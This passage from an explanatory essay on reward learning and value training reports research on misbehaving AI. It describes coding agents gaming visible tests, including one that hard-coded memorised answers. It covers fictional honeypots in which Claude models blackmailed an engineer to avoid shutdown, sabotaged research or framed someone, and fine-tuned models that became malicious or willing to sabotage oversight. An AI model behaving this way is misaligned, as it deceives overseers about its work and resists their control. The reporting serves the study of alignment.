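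Their smallest example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a waiting state, which earns 0. From there it can try to move to a second state, the means, where each step earns −1. From the means it can stay or go on to the third state, the end, which earns a large reward. The agent then returns to waiting. Suppose the end earns 100 and each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds 1 percent of the time. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the means forever gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

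In reinforcement learning, the "value" of a state is the reward an agent can expect to collect from there onward, which has nothing to do with moral values. The means has a high value because the end is only one step away. The table gives values relative to the waiting state, and a faulty reward that mixes 97 percent true reward with 3 percent value:

| State | True reward | Value | Faulty reward |
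|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.1 | 1.94 |
| End | 100 | 99.0 | 99.97 |

The faulty reward looks almost right, since reaching the end earns about 50 times as much as being at the means. But an agent can collect the 99.97 only once per round, so completing rounds earns about 1.00 per step, while staying at the means earns 1.94. An agent that maximizes the faulty reward will stay there forever and get the worst possible true reward. With these numbers, a mixture containing just over 2 percent value would be enough to cause this.

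Marklund and colleagues prove that in this three-state example, any share of value in the mixture, however small, leads to the worst possible outcome if the reward for the end is large enough and the agent's chances to return to it are rare enough.

Learning from comparisons can produce this mixture because people judge a clip partly by where it seems to be heading, but the preference formula assumes they judge only what happens within it. Marklund and colleagues consider the extreme case in which people compare single steps from the same starting point and take future prospects fully into account. With unlimited data, the reward model then learns the value of each state instead of its reward. More comparisons don't help, because the model fits people's choices correctly but under a wrong assumption about what they mean. With longer clips, it learns a blend of value and reward.

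In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a character has to climb a ladder to get a key. In 2018, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could collect the reward for finishing the level only once, but it could keep collecting the reward for being close.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on records of good therapy. Getting a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute is a step toward a cure. But a cured patient stops coming, so the highest-scoring therapist might repeat the one-minute exercise forever.

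The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect few real reward models to mix reward and value as neatly as their definition requires. Confusing the two is also not always harmful. They cite work by Knox and others on rewards that measure how good an action is compared with the best one available. Maximizing such a reward exactly leads to the right behavior, but agents did poorly in experiments when the learned reward only approximated it.

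Long before *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton and Andrew Barto warned in their 1998 textbook that the reward is "not the place to impart to the agent prior knowledge" about how to reach a goal. That advice is harder to follow when the reward comes from people's judgments than when a person writes it, because people's beliefs about the best method affect what they prefer to see.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

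Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy without doing what the proxy was supposed to measure. Coding agents, which are programs that write software, are a good place to look for it, because people often can't read all the code the agents produce and rely on automated tests instead. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a data-reading program of about 1,500 lines to the core of an operating system of about 110,000 lines.

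The agents had a written specification and could run a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. For a database, one test might check that it can join two tables and another that it can group the results. A hidden set of tests combined the same features, as real users would. The measure of reward hacking is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones differed greatly. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden test scores averaged roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts. The largest gap on projects under 10,000 lines was 21 points. On projects over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. At the 90th percentile, the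 gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in project size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More capable models had smaller gaps, but letting agents work longer did not reliably close them.

One agent, asked to write a compiler, plainly cheated by producing 2,900 lines that looked up the test inputs in a table of memorized answers. Much of the rest of the gap may be ordinary bad engineering, since a program can pass tests of separate features even if nobody made those features work together. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counts the exploits themselves and reports much lower rates, from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its tasks are also different, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

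A reward can also strengthen a feature that nobody had considered. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Much of the increase came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of answers but 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

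OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful language. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, it found that the reward gave higher scores to those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked. The company applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without them. It then trained later models on some of the model's answers, which probably reinforced the habit.

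The goblins were mostly harmless, and people noticed them because the word is unusual. A reward that slightly favored agreeing with the user, for example, would be much harder to spot by reading the model's answers.

### How a written text gets into a network

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish long documents about how their models should behave. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss Anthropic's constitution, which is about 20,000 words long. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior." OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026 around five values: being faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, helping people make their own decisions, and acting with care. OpenAI said that its models do not yet fully reflect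 the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Neither document contains a formula for harm or care. A language model has already formed concepts for such words from the text it trained on, and those concepts determine what the document means in practice. The document can affect the model's weights only through the usual kinds of training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic does this:

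1. Language models write a large number of documents about the constitution, along with stories about AI systems that live up to it. The new model learns to predict this text word by word, just as it learned from books and websites.
2. The model trains on example conversations. An existing model writes the answers and then revises them with the relevant part of the constitution in view.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many tasks and receives rewards for good behavior.

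The new model therefore learns the constitution partly through an older model's interpretation of it. This matters a good deal, since leaving out the revision step in one set of example conversations raised the rate of bad behavior in later tests from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

OpenAI describes its Model Spec more as a target. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the spec is written mainly for people, including OpenAI's staff, and that different parts need different training methods. OpenAI also warns that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

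### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested these methods on a known problem. In fictional scenarios, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time across three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

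The team first trained the AI on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted the temptation in similar scenarios, but this lowered the rate only to 15 percent. The team then produced new examples by instructing the model that wrote them to think carefully about ethics, honesty and human oversight, and removed the instruction before training. The AI in these examples behaved just as well as before but was more likely to explain why. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

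Choosing examples by reward model scores worked worse than the first method. Kutasov and colleagues think the reward model, much like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such situations.

A third set of examples reached the same low rate with about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest honeypot set. In these examples, a person faced the dilemma and asked the AI for advice, so the AI never had to resist anything itself. This result is better evidence that the model learned something general, because the training differed so much from the test. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on imitation honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unrelated situations far more often than its successor, Opus 4.5.

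Documents and stories helped too. With enough of them, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In tests with a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work by Li et al., who trained models on synthetic documents about an AI following its specification. They wanted a model that had practiced one principle of the specification to apply the others as well. Li et al. also called for experiments on how to write such documents, since companies now settle most of these questions by discussion.

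Anthropic was testing its own models, and the honeypots were fictional scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. They also found that a trained model gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" In the terms used earlier, the model represented the values in the constitution better than it adopted them. The gap remained in Opus 4.5.

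### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of training can also spread in ways that developers don't want. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer coding requests with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This is the best-known case of emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result and got the same effect from 6,000 examples of bad advice in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice in the same subjects had no such effect.

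To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues split the model's activations into 2.1 million candidate features and looked for those that had become more active. They found ten that strongly affected misbehavior. The most important, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active on text by or about unpleasant characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better.

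The model had apparently learned from ordinary text what a malicious character is like. Acting like one is a simple way to give bad advice, and the network could already do it, whereas learning to give bad advice only about cars would require a more specific change. Reinforcement learning had the same effect, even though a reward carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training easily leads to general malice.

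The damage was easy to repair in their experiments. After training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to restore normal behavior. Realistic training data also caused less damage than synthetic data. When a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not malicious in general.

Asking a model about its values is not a reliable way to check them. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained an open model from Alibaba on six narrow kinds of bad behavior. Some of the resulting models that caused harm described themselves as misaligned, while others described themselves as aligned.

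### Which values change together?

Teaching a model good values can have side effects as well. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic also made them more sycophantic and less accurate. Liu and colleagues tried to measure and predict such effects so that developers could know about them before, for example, adding a line about empathy to a constitution.

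Researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four base models on one value at a time. Two models were from the Olmo family and two from the Qwen family, and each had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. One training method taught the model to prefer answers that showed the value over answers that did not, using 4,000 pairs for each value. The other had it imitate answers that showed the value. Only 49 of the values had enough suitable pairs, so the main comparison uses those 49 for training and all 66 for testing.

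The tests were 11,188 short dilemmas in which two values recommend different actions. Another language model judged how well each response fitted a value, which gives an average score between 0 and 1. If a is the model's score for one value before training on another, and a′ is its score afterwards, the generalization score is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rose, and G = (a′ − a)/a if it fell

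Suppose a model's honesty score is 0.6. If training on empathy raises it to 0.8, the score has moved half the distance to a perfect score of 1, so G is 0.5. If the score falls to 0.45, it has dropped by a quarter, so G is −0.25. Calculating G for every combination gives a 49-by-66 table for each model and training method.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these tables before any training on the values. The usual approach is to compare the descriptions of two values, on the assumption that similarly worded ones will change together. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the real effects, where 1 means the right order and 0 means no relationship. Other methods used the model's activations while it processed answers that supported or opposed each value. One of these used persona vectors, which developers also use for steering. The best activation-based methods reached 0.45.

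The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because a measure of similarity gives the same number in both directions, while training on empathy can affect honesty more than the reverse. A correlation of 0.45 still leaves most of the variation unexplained. But it is striking that the descriptions gave almost no indication of which values would move together, because descriptions are what people read and edit when they write a constitution.

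The activations also helped predict how firmly a model would hold to its training. Liu and colleagues trained versions of one model on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a message that went against those values into each model's side of a conversation, and checked whether the model returned to them. Models returned to their values more often when the six values had similar persona vectors, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the descriptions of the values made no significant difference. Developers might therefore be able to test a draft constitution for conflicts before paying to train on it.

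Different models organized the values in much the same way. For each combination of model and training method, the team used persona vectors to calculate how similar every pair of values was. The average correlation between these sets of similarities was 0.84, and the lowest was 0.75. This supports the idea of natural abstractions, at least for models that were all trained on a great deal of human text. However, the result only concerns how models represent values. Two models can both represent honesty as close to fairness and far from deference without holding any of those values.

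All 66 values in the study are ones that a company wanted its AI to have, so the maps may look different for cruelty or greed. Real training also combines many values with much other material, which may change how the values interact.

### Is this hand design or learning?

It is a mixture, and the division between the two has moved with each method:

| Method | People set | Training sets |
|---|---|---|
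| Inverse reinforcement learning | Features of the reward; demonstrations | Weights on the features |
| Reward models | Comparisons; the formula that links reward to choice | Features of the reward and their weights |
| Written values | The text; its order of priority; how examples are made; the tests | What the words mean in practice; which other values change too |

A constitution resembles hand design in that people again write down what matters, but the network learns how to recognize it. SIFT's designers wrote the calculation as well as the aim, and it gave the same numbers for the same picture every time. The word "harm" in a constitution is more like the label on a photograph of a Samoyed, which specifies what to recognize but not how. A label works only if training can detect the network's mistakes, and for harm, training relies on other models, reward models and a limited number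 of tests to do this.

People have the most direct influence over the order of priority. The Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority, which determines whether users can override it. In the October revision, OpenAI moved a rule about controlling side effects from the highest level to one that users can override, and removed sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious." Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets both changes and objects to OpenAI's description of the removed sections as style guidance.

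Another rule covers users who ask for help with self-control. If a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake, the model should check first. If the user asks for the cake "even though I told you not to," it should order the cake. OpenAI could have made the earlier instruction harder to override, as Mowshowitz would prefer. Data could not have settled the question, so someone at OpenAI had to choose. OpenAI writes more generally that intelligence alone doesn't determine which tradeoffs to make between values. It has also chosen not to give its models the goal of benefiting humanity on their own initiative. It regards that as the company's goal and wants models to follow instructions within limits.

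Models do not always follow written rules, and developers often combine several methods when something goes wrong. To keep goblins out of its models' answers, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, dropped the reward that favored them and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the same habit, so OpenAI added a written instruction against goblins to its coding tool, Codex. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want them.
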